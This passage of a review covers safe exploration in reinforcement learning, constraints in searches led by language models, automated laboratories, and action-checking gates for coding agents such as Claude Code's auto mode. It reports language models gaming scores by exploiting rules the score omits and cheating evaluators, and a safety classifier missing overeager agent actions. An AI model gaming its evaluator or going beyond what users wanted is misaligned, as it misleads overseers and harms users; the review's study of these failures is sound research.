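| HalfCheetah (moves in a vertical plane) | 3,899 | 15 |
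| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 |
| Go1 (model of a real four-legged robot) | 17,458 | 830 |

SafeExplorer's final reward matched or exceeded PPO's. The difference was largest on Ant, where SafeExplorer scored 2,698 and PPO 259. The constraint made it possible to learn Ant within the 8 million steps allowed, presumably because without it the agent falls too soon to learn much from each attempt.

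The corrected update was not the main reason for this success. When Daneshmand and colleagues left the bias in, the reward on HalfCheetah and Go1 was at least as high as with the full method, but the robots fell 3.4 to 11 times as often. Removing the bias alone gave the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah, 1,982, because the robot then learned nothing directly from the takeover steps.

Two additions made up for this. The first replaces the robot's forecast at the start of a takeover with a calculated value. If the controller and the environment are predictable, a successful takeover of $k$ steps is worth $\gamma^k$ times the value of the state in which the robot regains control, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.99 here). With this, the reward on HalfCheetah rose to 3,870 in five runs, but a separate batch of ten runs averaged 2,608, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

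The second addition trains the robot to imitate the controller, but only in takeovers that ended with the robot back in the safe region, a filter called a hard outcome gate. It raised the reward by 1,036 on Go1 and by 2,524 on Ant. No version without it reached the target reward on Ant in more than two of ten runs, while the full method did in all ten. The Ant's controller completed only 70% to 91% of takeovers in a test, so the robot had to learn to recover on its own. It learned this well enough to earn a reward of 3,124 with the controller switched off, compared with 299 for PPO.

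Daneshmand and colleagues also tried soft gates, which weight each takeover by how much the robot's prospects improved, minus the batch average. These gates were unstable on HalfCheetah and Go1 because the robot imitated failed recoveries. Subtracting the average probably contributes to this. If three takeovers all end in falls and change the robot's prospects by −2, −10 and −30, the average is −14 and the weights are +12, +4 and −16, so the robot would imitate the first two failures.

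Even the hard gate cannot make up for a very poor controller. On another robot, Walker2D, controllers below the required standard led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and ruined the learning. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before using it in training.

### Danger that looks cheaper than it is

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested two standard CMDP algorithms, which have no recovery controller and instead learn to keep the expected number of falls under a limit. On Go1, one ended up at 0.96 falls per episode, although its limit was 0.05.

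*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why such algorithms exceed their own limits. The learner estimates the future cost of each action and, when it is over the limit, chooses the action with the lowest estimate, which is often an underestimate.

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With four actions, the average drops to 8.25. The learner uses these lowest estimates to calculate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads to those states too. Dangerous states with high rewards then appear to meet the cost limit, and the learner explores them. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two common algorithms with the true costs, averaged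 over 1,000 episodes, and found that the estimates were consistently too low.

Their method, MICE, remembers the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. For a state $s$, the extra cost before scaling is

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}},$$

where $l_i$ is the distance from $s$ to the $i$-th closest remembered state, the sum covers the ten closest, and $\xi = 0.001$. It is about 3.2 if all ten are identical to $s$, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and only 0.1 at a distance of 1. The learner reduces the weight of this extra cost when its estimates start to exceed the costs it observes.

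Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. It broke the cost limit much less than other constrained methods and earned a similar or higher reward. In the running tasks, it learned at least as fast as the other methods. Adding the same extra cost everywhere worked less well. It lowered the reward, and raising the constant from 3 to 5 increased violations. Caution near known dangers seems to help exploration more than general caution, which mostly wastes effort. However, MICE has to visit some unsafe states before it can remember them, unless an engineer fills the memory from existing data.

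### Starting from a policy that is already safe

A learner can avoid these early violations if it starts with a policy that is safe but not very good, called a policy prior. An engineer can train one in a simulator or on old data. The SOOPER algorithm, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), uses the prior as the substitute.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 18, SOOPER allows an action with an estimated future cost of 5, but switches to the prior if the estimate is 8. The estimate includes an extra amount for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent collects data, so SOOPER switches to the prior less often over time.

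SOOPER credits an override differently from both methods in the maze example, and nobody has to choose the size of a punishment. The agent improves its policy by practising in a learned model of its environment. A practice run ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the prior would earn from there. If the prior could still collect 60 points, the override is worth about 60, so the agent has a reason to look for a safe route that earns more.

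Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget and its average regret per episode approaches zero. In five tasks where the prior came from an inaccurate simulator, SOOPER always stayed within the budget and did at least as well as every other method that stayed within it. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward while staying within the budget.

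A follow-up algorithm, SBSRL, handles uncertainty by sampling many possible models of the environment and requiring the policy to be safe in all of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tested a version that had to be safe only in the average model. That version exceeded the safety limit in both simulated tasks and had higher costs on the race car, while the full method stayed safe throughout.

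SBSRL also requires each episode's policy to be expected to yield a minimum amount of new information. A policy that pursues reward often meets this requirement anyway, in which case it has no effect. On a pendulum task, SBSRL found a near-best policy faster than an algorithm that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing reward. Like SafeOpt on the dial, though, SBSRL is only guaranteed to find the best policy it can reach from the prior through safe policies.

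### Slowing only the moves towards danger

Replacing an action outright is often unnecessary, because a gate can adjust it instead. Magliano and colleagues work with a safety layer called ATACOM, which slows a robot near a limit such as the edge of a table. In the simplest case, with one limit and one direction of movement, it multiplies the robot's speed by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}}, \qquad \alpha = e^{\beta\mu} - 1,$$

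where $\mu$ is the distance to the limit and $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the slowing begins. The factor is 86% when $\beta\mu = 1$ and 10% when $\beta\mu = 0.1$.

The original layer slows movement both toward the limit and away from it. A robot that has drifted close to the limit therefore retreats at a tenth of the speed it chose, and spends much of its early training stuck there. Directional Constraints, the new version, calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to the limit. If it wouldn't, the layer sets $\alpha$ to a large constant, which makes the factor almost 1 and lets the robot retreat at nearly full speed. The safety guarantee is unchanged as long as the layer's model of the robot is accurate.

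Over 15 runs per task, robots with Directional Constraints learned faster than those with the original layer in every task, and their final performance was better overall. Violations were close to zero with both layers. Directional Constraints allowed slightly more in the first stage of training and generally as few or fewer after that. In the hardest task, a full robot arm playing air hockey, faster movement led to small violations because the model left out the motors' torque.

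The gain was less consistent when the robot had to learn the limits from data. It learned faster when it controlled velocity, but there was no clear difference when it controlled acceleration.

These comparisons are between two safety layers. The unconstrained learner described earlier was soft actor-critic (SAC), which broke the rules to score higher on two tasks and could not learn the one with the full robot arm. On the robot arm, SAC lacked the information in the constraints, which describe the workspace around the table and the positions the arm's joints can reach. This information probably spares a constrained learner much useless movement.

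### Comparing the results

| Study | Compared with an unconstrained learner? | Final reward | Learning speed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues, post-posed shield | yes | same or higher | faster in most tasks | none |
| Daneshmand and colleagues, SafeExplorer | yes | same or higher | reached the Ant target in 10 of 10 runs, against 0 for PPO | 21 to 255 times fewer falls |
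| Magliano and colleagues, Directional Constraints | in two of three tasks | lower where breaking the rules pays | better than or similar to SAC, faster than the original layer | close to zero |
| Gao and colleagues, MICE | no | similar to or higher than other constrained methods | similar or faster in the running tasks | far fewer |
| Wendl and colleagues, SOOPER | no | at least equal to other methods that stayed safe | no separate measure | within the limit |
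| Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL | no | near-best | faster than one safe method on the pendulum | within the limit |

Only the first three studies compare their methods with an unconstrained learner in the main experiments. They suggest that overriding an agent's actions often speeds up learning when accidents cut attempts short. The other three can't show this, but they do show that some safe methods explore more efficiently than others.

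The table also leaves out the training of the safe fallback. When Daneshmand and colleagues include falls from training the recovery controllers, the reduction in falls shrinks from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2.0-fold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. For Ant, this implies about 18,000 falls before the main training began. If ten training runs shared the Ant controller, the reduction there would be about 14-fold.

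## Constraints inside searches led by language models

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can write its own plans, computer programs or formulas. Researchers therefore use it to lead searches in which nobody could list the candidates beforehand.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that most searches led by language models share. A search algorithm picks some earlier candidates and shows them to the language model. The language model, acting as the proposer, writes a new candidate based on them. An evaluator, often an ordinary program, scores the result, and the system adds it to an archive. In an evolutionary search, the language model rewrites promising candidates, which replaces random mutation. In a tree search, the algorithm balances choosing branches that have scored well with choosing those it has rarely tried,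 and the language model proposes the next step.

A constraint can enter this loop at several points. The designer can write it into the instructions or remove options before the language model proposes anything. During the search, a program can check each proposal and reject it or lower its score. At the end, a filter can remove results that violate the constraint. Instructions take almost no computing time, but the language model may not follow them. A final filter is reliable if its check is reliable, but the search may have spent most of its effort on candidates that the filter rejects.

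In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' own system, the language model also takes over the search algorithm's role. It looks up earlier attempts in a database, runs its own experiments and decides which candidates to submit to the evaluator. This makes constraints harder to place, because a filter on submissions doesn't cover the experiments the agent runs before submitting. A rule about those experiments has to apply to the agent's tools.

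### Checking every step or only the finished plan

Suppose a plan has five steps, and each step the language model writes has a 20% chance of breaking a rule. If a program checks only finished plans, about 33% pass, so the model writes an average of about 15 steps for every valid plan. If the program checks each step and has the model replace any that fail, the average is 6.25. For a 20-step plan, the averages are about 1,700 and 25. This assumes that the program can judge each step separately and that one bad step doesn't make another more likely.

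*Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference in a version of the board game *Risk*. A player describes a strategy in ordinary language, and the system has to place the player's troops on a map of 21 territories as the player would have.

1. A language model turns the description into a list of pairs. Each pair has an intent in words, such as strengthening a border, and a constraint that a program can check, such as "place 5 troops on territory A".
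2. For each constraint in turn, the search walks down a tree of partial plans. At each point $v$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of
$$Q(v,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+N(v))}{1+N(v,a)}} + \lambda \log P(a),$$
where $Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $N$ counts earlier visits, and $P(a)$ is the probability that the language model gives the action under the current constraint. The constants $c$ and $\lambda$ set the weight of the last two terms.
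3. At the end of the path, the language model proposes several new actions. Only those that satisfy the constraint enter the tree. If none does, the algorithm falls back on a second test.
4. The system scores the new positions and passes the scores back up the tree.
5. When it has used every constraint, it takes the best path and deletes any action that the constraints don't support. It doesn't replace deleted actions, so the plan may be incomplete.

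Alrashedy and colleagues compared this with a version that applies the constraints only after the language model has generated its candidates. Both versions used GPT-4.1, ran on the same 100 examples, and had the same budget for generating candidates.

| When the constraints apply | Time per example | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| After generation | 13.6 seconds | 0.86 |
| During the search | 9.8 seconds | 0.75 |

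The earth mover's distance measures how far the system's placement is from the player's. If the two placements were piles of earth, it would be the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much has to move and how far. Lower is better, and 0 means that the placements are identical. Checking during the search took 28% less time and reduced the distance by 13%. The late filter often failed because an early step had broken a constraint and the search got no further.

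The gain in quality is harder to interpret than the gain in time. On all 1,053 examples, the full method reached a distance of 0.51 with GPT-4.1, so the 100 examples were either harder or run differently. On the full set, a tree search without constraints scored 0.76, worse than asking GPT-4.1 directly for a placement (0.60) or asking it to reason step by step without search (0.54). Much of the improvement from adding constraints therefore only offset the harm done by the unconstrained search.

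### Constraints that are wrong or too strict

A language model that writes its own constraints will get some of them wrong. About 82% of the territories in the extracted constraints were ones the player had used, and the constraints included about 81% of the territories they should have.

Alrashedy and colleagues tested how much errors matter by replacing the number of troops with a wrong one in 10%, 20% or 30% of the constraints on 100 examples. The placements got gradually worse as the share of wrong constraints rose. This is a mild test, since a wrong number still sends troops to the right territory. Constraints that name the wrong territory, which they list among the method's main failures, could do more damage.

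Over-pruning is another failure on that list. One player wrote that the yellow continent was a good base from which to reach any other. The system turned this into a constraint and put all 14 troops on a single yellow territory. The player had put 3 there and spread the other 11 over four territories on the green, blue and purple continents. The constraint excluded the player's better placement before the search could compare the two. This is the game's equivalent of a false block, and a longer search under the same constraint wouldn't have corrected it.

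Alrashedy and colleagues also tested the method on 200 examples with parts of it removed. The distance rose from 0.51 to 0.52 without the constraints, to 0.53 without the intents, and to 0.79 without either. So once the language model has written down what the player wants, the checkable constraint adds very little to the quality of the plan. The constraint probably helps mainly by saving time, which this test didn't measure.

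### A search for formulas, with and without physical rules

Chemists use a formula called a density functional to calculate a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons. Nobody knows the exact formula, and chemists have proposed more than 200 approximations. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for a better one, starting from ωB97M-V, a leading human design.

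In each of about 400 rounds, the language model plans a change to an earlier formula, writes the code, and then records why the change worked or failed. A program fits the formula's parameters to known molecular energies and measures its error $J$ on other data. The score is

$$\frac{3.45}{J} \times 0.9^{\,n},$$

where $n$ is the number of rules that the formula breaks. A formula that breaks one rule therefore needs an error 10% lower to match one that breaks none.

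Three of the four rules come from physics, and the fourth is technical. The last column of the table shows how much the best formula from a search without penalties violated each rule. A millihartree (mHa) is a small unit of energy.

| Rule | Tolerance | Best formula without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two kinds of electron spin leaves the energy unchanged | 0.01 mHa | 3.5 mHa |
| One part of the formula takes its known value in a uniform gas of electrons | 0.5% | 1.67% |
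| The same part stays unchanged when the whole molecule is stretched evenly | 0.1 mHa | 12.2 mHa |
| A finer calculation grid gives nearly the same energy | 0.015 kcal/mol | 0.100 kcal/mol |

Every top-scoring formula in that search broke at least three of the four rules, and most broke all four. One trick was a term that treats the two kinds of spin differently, which is physically wrong but happened to reduce the error on molecules such as oxygen.

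| Rules enforced | Language model | Error (kcal/mol) | Improvement on ωB97M-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seed 2.0 | 3.81 | 6.6% |
| The three physical rules | Seed 2.0 | 3.70 | 9.1% |
| All four | Seed 2.0 | 3.83 | 5.9% |
| The three physical rules | GPT-5.4 | 3.90 | 4.3% |
| All four | GPT-5.4 | 3.90 | 4.2% |

The search without rules could have proposed the best formula found under three rules, but its error was higher even on the data that guided the search (3.95 against 3.65). The three rules seem to have kept the language model from using its 400 proposals on unphysical shortcuts.

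The fourth rule had the opposite effect. Seed 2.0 found its best formula in round 384, compared with round 197 under three rules, and the later formula was worse. With GPT-5.4, the fourth rule made almost no difference. Duston and colleagues report only the best formula for each setting, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. They also calculated every error with electron densities from the old formula, and the errors could change when chemists use the new formulas to calculate the densities too.

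More rounds didn't make up for the stricter rules. When Duston and colleagues extended the search under four rules from 400 to 800 rounds, error on the data guiding the search fell slightly, but error on the data reserved for the final test rose substantially. The language models had found another shortcut that no rule covered. They copied the best formula so far, froze its parameters and added a tiny correction that happened to fit the guiding data.

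### Rule-breaking ancestors, and what carries over to safety

In the search with three rules, the winning formula descended from one that broke a rule. In round 18, the language model replaced a polynomial with a ratio of two polynomials. The error fell from 4.40 to 4.17, but the formula no longer gave the right value for a uniform gas. With the penalty, it scored 0.74, below its parent's 0.78. The system kept it anyway, along with a note that the constant in the denominator must stay fixed. Its descendants in rounds 82 and 106 avoided the mistake, and in round 197 the system merged the one from round 106 with a formula from a separate line to produce the winning formula.

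A ban would have deleted the formula from round 18. The penalty only lowered its rank, and the formula could still have descendants because the system picked 80% of parents at random from the whole archive. This is a real case of a forbidden candidate serving as a stepping stone, as in the dial example.

These are validity constraints, though, and they affect search efficiency differently from safety constraints. A formula that breaks a physical law gives wrong answers but harms nobody during the search, so the system could test it and learn from it. A search that mixes real chemicals can't safely test a toxic or explosive mixture except in simulation.

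The physical rules also help the search find the right formula, because a formula that breaks them is likely to fail on new molecules. A ban on a toxic solvent gives no information about which recipe makes the strongest material, so the gain from 6.6% to 9.1% may not carry over to safety rules.

The tendency to exploit any rule that the score leaves out probably does carry over. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that a language model could cheat several evaluators used by earlier systems, and they had to correct these evaluators before comparing results. If a safety rule appears only in the instructions, a long search for high scores may well find candidates that break it.

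### A tighter envelope on a small graph

The physical rules seem to have helped the search, but in Song's envelope model, tightening a constraint can only make a goal harder to reach. The model's critical parameter $p_c$ is the smallest weight $p$ at which the sum $\sum_n N_n p^n$ reaches 1, where $N_n$ is again the number of permitted routes of length $n$. The coverage index is $1 - p_c$, and a higher index means the goal is easier to reach.

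Suppose a language model is revising a draft and can turn it into version A, B or C. A and B each lead to the goal in one more revision. C leads to D or E, and each of those leads to the goal in one more revision. There are two routes of two steps and two routes of three, so $p_c$ solves $2p^2 + 2p^3 = 1$, which gives $p_c \approx 0.565$. The table shows what happens as the safety envelope removes transitions.

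| Transitions removed | Two-step routes | Three-step routes | Shortest route | $p_c$ | Coverage index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| A to goal | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.657 | 0.343 |
| A and B to goal | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.794 | 0.206 |
| A, B and D to goal | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Removing A's last step leaves the shortest route at two steps but halves the number of such routes. Removing B's last step as well forces every route through C and makes the shortest one 50% longer. In the last row, only one route is left, so $p_c$ is 1 and the index is 0. Song assigns the same value to a goal that no route reaches, so the index does not separate a goal that an agent can reach by one safe route from one it cannot reach at all.

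Song ran two tests of the shape of these graphs. In one, several language models chose moves on a 5 × 5 grid, and the moves they agreed on always led closer to the target. In the other, a language model repeatedly revised formulas to fit a dataset, and only about 2% of the formulas lay on loops. If language models rarely loop back, short routes dominate the sum, and an envelope that removes the shortest routes does the most damage. But Song didn't test whether agents with tighter envelopes take longer to find an answer.

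The density search suggests why the prediction can fail. Song's sum counts the routes an agent could take without weighting them by how likely the agent is to take them. A language model with 400 proposals explores only a tiny part of its graph, so removing a useless region that the model would tend to explore can affect efficiency more than losing a few good routes.

Song advises starting with a tight envelope and loosening it once the search has nearly exhausted what it can reach. This suits rules that an engineer adds for convenience. If a rule prevents harm, the engineer can loosen it only where better knowledge shows it was too strict.

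### Failed experiments in automated laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines robots that make and measure samples with a program that chooses the next experiment. Some experiments are infeasible because the robot can't carry them out or they leave nothing to measure. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), broken constraints and poor models of feasibility are the most frequent failures in these laboratories. Agents without an explicit model of which experiments are feasible waste trials on mixtures that separate or clog the dispenser.

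*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom et al., 2025) measured how constraints affect search in simulated laboratories. Its program learns from failed experiments to estimate the probability that a candidate is feasible. One version tries only candidates whose estimated probability is above a chosen threshold.

They tested it on two sets of candidates. The first had 1,276 possible solar-cell materials, of which 92% were too unstable to use, and the program had to find any one of seven good ones. The second had 270 possible drug molecules, of which 21% were impossible to make, and the program had to find the best. The counts below are approximate because they come from multiplying the average shares that Hickman and colleagues report.

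| Strategy | Solar materials: experiments | of which failed | Drugs: experiments | of which failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 174 | 156 | 136 | 36 |
| Ignore past failures | 114 | 99 | 21 | 7 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 73 | 61 | 22 | 6 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 52 | 39 | 29 | 8 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 74 | 58 | 44 | 9 |

When most candidates were infeasible, a moderate threshold cut the number of experiments by more than half compared with ignoring failures. When few were infeasible, the strictest threshold doubled the number of experiments, presumably because the program rejected many good molecules it was unsure of. The strictest threshold reduced the share of drug experiments that failed from 33% to 20%, but the search took so much longer that the number of failures was no lower. A laboratory that wants to limit accidents should therefore look at the total number of failures as well as the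 rate.

Hickman and colleagues advise researchers to estimate what share of candidates is infeasible before choosing a strategy, and suggest a threshold near 0.8 if failures are very costly. They assume that failures are inconvenient and exclude searches where a single violation would be catastrophic. Chemists had tried to make only 96 of the 270 drug molecules, and a statistical model supplied the results for the rest.

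A badly recorded failure can misdirect a search, as happened in an automated laboratory led by language models. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes and supervises optimisation programs, while a conventional optimiser proposes most of the experiments. In one task, the agent had to mix ethanol and a detergent so that a droplet met a surface at an angle of 65°. The optimiser proposed 60% ethanol, but the equipment could reach only about 50%. The agent's program recorded the failure as an angle of 180°, the worst possible result, and the next eight proposals all stayed below 20% ethanol.

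The agent then lowered the limit to 50%, with the operator's approval. Two later measurements failed at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, because a lamp had shifted. The program recorded these as 180° too, which steered the optimiser away from a promising region. When the agent reviewed the results, it found the mistake and restarted the search with the 18 valid measurements, treating failed ones as missing data. The best angle of the campaign, 67.8°, came from the final experiment, at the highest ethanol concentration the equipment allowed. If the program had included the 50% limit from the start, it could have searched right up to it.

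In a simulated search for porous materials, only 420 of 2,800 combinations of building blocks fitted together. After the first campaign, the agent therefore limited its search to a list of combinations that did. Every candidate in the next campaign was feasible, but the best result improved only modestly.

To learn limits from failures, an agent must also take its results into account. Möller and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers shuffled the measured outcomes before showing them to a language model that was choosing experiments. The model's performance hardly changed, so it was apparently relying on what it had learned in training. An agent like that could keep proposing mixtures that had already failed, which is a reason to have an ordinary program keep the record of failures.

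Möller and colleagues put the limits for a chemical flow reactor in the laboratory's own software, which rejects requests that the equipment can't carry out. A technician also has to confirm the vial layout before any reaction starts. The agent found that the reactor's lamp had only five brightness settings, although the operator's table listed a continuous range, and limited its search to those five. The yield rose from 30% to 59% over 23 valid experiments. Möller and colleagues didn't run the campaign without these checks, so it isn't clear whether the checks reduced or increased the number of experiments needed.

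## Checking each proposed action before it runs

Möller and colleagues' reactor software applies its limits only after the agent has made a request. Many AI agents now work with a similar check, which reviews each command, database change or machine setting before it runs. Every check takes time, and a blocked proposal wastes the effort spent on it. But an unsafe action can waste far more of both, because somebody has to repair the damage before the search can continue.

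### When a check pays for itself

The following formula is plain arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose an agent makes one proposal after another until one succeeds. Each proposal costs $m$ to write and $x$ to run, and recovering from an unsafe action costs $R$, including any reset. The costs can be in seconds, dollars or steps. A proposal succeeds with probability $p$ and is unsafe with probability $u$, and every successful proposal is safe. One success then costs on average

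$$\frac{m + x + uR}{p}.$$

A gate adds a cost $g$ per check. It catches a share $d$ of the unsafe proposals and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the safe ones, so the agent also loses some of its successes. The average cost becomes

$$\frac{m + g + x\,\big(1 - ud - (1-u)f\big) + u(1-d)R}{p\,(1-f)}.$$

The factor after $x$ is the share of proposals that still run, and $u(1-d)$ is the share that are unsafe but pass the gate. In the table, writing a proposal takes 1 unit, running it takes 4 and checking it takes 0.5. One in five proposals is unsafe, one in twenty succeeds, and the gate catches 90% of the unsafe ones.

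| Recovery cost | Safe proposals blocked | Cost per success without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 180 | 106 |
| 20 | 20% | 180 | 113.5 |
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 97 |
| 0 | 20% | 100 | 103.5 |

Checking each action before it runs cuts the agent's effort by about 40% when unsafe actions are hard to recover from. When unsafe actions do no damage, the check saves only the effort of running them, and a 20% false-block rate outweighs that small saving.

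Comparing the two costs gives a simple condition. The gate makes the search cheaper when

$$g + fm < u\,(d - f)\,(x + R).$$

The left side is the effort of running the check and replacing wrongly blocked proposals. The right side is the effort the agent saves by not running unsafe actions or having to recover from them. It contains $d - f$ because each false block forces another proposal, which may be unsafe. A gate that blocks safe and unsafe proposals equally often therefore never reduces total effort. With the numbers in the table, the gate breaks even at 12% false blocks if recovery takes no effort and at 66% if it takes 20 units.

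The condition does not depend on the success rate $p$, so it is the same whether one proposal in twenty succeeds or one in a million. This assumes that successful proposals are safe. The assumption fails in the maze if the gate blocks the ledge, because that removes successes as well as accidents.

The formula also assumes that false blocks happen at random and that the agent learns nothing from a block. If a gate always blocks the one action that leads to the goal, more proposals won't help.

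### Approval prompts in coding agents

Many coding agents rely on a person to approve their actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user to approve commands and file changes. InfoQ (2025) reports Anthropic's view that constant approval requests slow work down, leave the agent waiting and cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

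The approval rates suggest that most prompts don't change what the agent does. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of them. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the figure was 97%. Most of these commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate isn't a failure in itself. But Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's safety data, reports that testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

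Auto mode replaces the person with a second AI model that classifies each action as safe or unsafe. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands, and its block rate did not change as the session went on.

Suppose an agent takes 5 seconds to write a command and 5 to run it, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A person reviewing each command takes 20 seconds, catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones and rejects 3% of the safe ones. This review saves time only if a dangerous command takes more than about 53 hours to fix. An automatic check that takes 1 second, catches 89% of the dangerous commands and blocks 0.4% of the safe ones saves time if the fix takes more than about 19 minutes. The delays and the danger rate are made up, but human review does badly here mainly because it is both slow and unreliable.

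The 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's measurements, which the security company Backslash Security repeats. The same measurements show that the gate missed 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, describes how the gate keeps checks fast. A quick first filter errs towards blocking and wrongly flags about 8.5% of real traffic, and a second stage examines the flagged actions more closely. The first filter's high rate of false blocks does little harm because the second stage corrects most of them. If the filter took 0.5 seconds and the second stage 5, the average check on a safe action would take about 0.9 seconds.

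An outside test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the study, in which researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as instructions to clean up old branches or cancel jobs.

| Test of the automatic gate | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 89% | not given |
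| Anthropic, published error rates | 83% of overeager actions | 0.4% |
| HKUST and ETH Zurich, ambiguous requests | 19% | 19.8% |

In the last row, the gate blocked safe actions slightly more often than unsafe ones, so by the break-even condition it could only slow the agent down. The requests were designed to be hard. Another AI model judged which actions were unsafe, and humans checked some of its judgments. Ordinary use is probably closer to Anthropic's figures, but the test shows that a gate's error rates depend on how clearly the user has said what is allowed.

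Anthropic also reports that its Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. Neither figure comes from a controlled experiment. Customers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive, and working longer without interruption isn't necessarily more useful. The gate also adds computing cost and delays each action, although in *Auto mode for Claude Code* Anthropic expects both effects to be small. If the gate repeatedly blocks an action that the agent keeps attempting, the user still gets a prompt.

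The value of human review seems to depend on what people are asked to review. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but people appear to read the plans, and a plan needs one review instead of dozens.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent can use only certain directories and network addresses. The user sets these limits once, and the agent needs approval only to go beyond them. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests. If every command previously required a 20-second prompt, the average wait per command would drop to 3.2 seconds.

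A sandbox also lowers the recovery cost $R$, because an action inside it can damage only what the sandbox contains. This makes a second check on each action less worthwhile. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability. A badly configured sandbox systematically blocks actions it should allow. Sandboxing isn't a complete defence either. Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in this kind of containment.

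### A gate on a simulated distillation column

The clearest study of false blocks comes from chemical engineering. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, and its operator sets purity targets for the products at the top and bottom. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model set these targets every five minutes in a simulated column, while a conventional controller adjusted the flows to meet them.

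Before a new target takes effect, the gate copies the state of the column and simulates the next 30 minutes under that target. It then checks the simulation against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and equipment. If the simulation breaks a limit, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last target it accepted. If there is no such target, the run ends.

The gate prevented the worst failures. When the feed to the column rose by 20%, the language model sometimes treated the column's disturbed state as its new goal and followed it further and further from the real one. At one operating point this happened in six of ten runs. Rosenthal measured error as the total deviation from the purity targets over an hour. The gate lowered the worst-case error from 11.5 to 0.77 and the median from 6.4 to 0.49. The conventional controller without a language model had an error of about 0.38.

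The gate could limit the drift but not reverse it. The first small steps away from the goal broke none of the nine limits, so the gate accepted them. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted. Adding one sentence to the model's instructions to clarify the goal worked better. With that sentence, none of ten runs drifted, and the median error without any gate was 0.13.

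In the main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, and 534 of those blocks had the same trigger. The target purity of the top product was 99%, which was also one of the nine limits. After many disturbances, the controller settled 0.00004 to 0.0006 above the target, so the simulation broke the limit even when the language model had proposed exactly the right target.

| What the block did | Number of blocks |
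|---|---|
| Replaced an off-target proposal with the correct target | 318 |
| Replaced the correct target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because no earlier target existed | 51 |

At least 262 of the 318 useful blocks also came from this purity limit, so the gate often stopped a bad proposal for an unrelated reason. After a 20% drop in the feed at the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of every 12 proposals, and the error was 0.06, compared with 0.20 without the gate. This left the language model with almost no control of the column, which reduced the error because its proposals were harmful in this case.

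At another operating point, the gate made the column impossible to run. All 50 runs ended at the first check, before any disturbance began. In the formula, this is a false-block rate of 100% on the only proposal that matters, so retries could not help. Without the gate, the language model had run the column at that point without drifting.

Rosenthal's first suggested remedy is to aim slightly inside the limit. Lowering the target by 0.001 would leave a margin larger than every overshoot he measured, though he hasn't tested this. Learners under strict feasibility also plan with a tighter limit than the real one. The numbers may not carry over to a real plant, because the study has a single author and a single simulated column, and the tests of the gate used only one language model. The mechanism probably does carry over, because engineers often set targets at the edge of what the rules allow.

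### What an agent learns from a block

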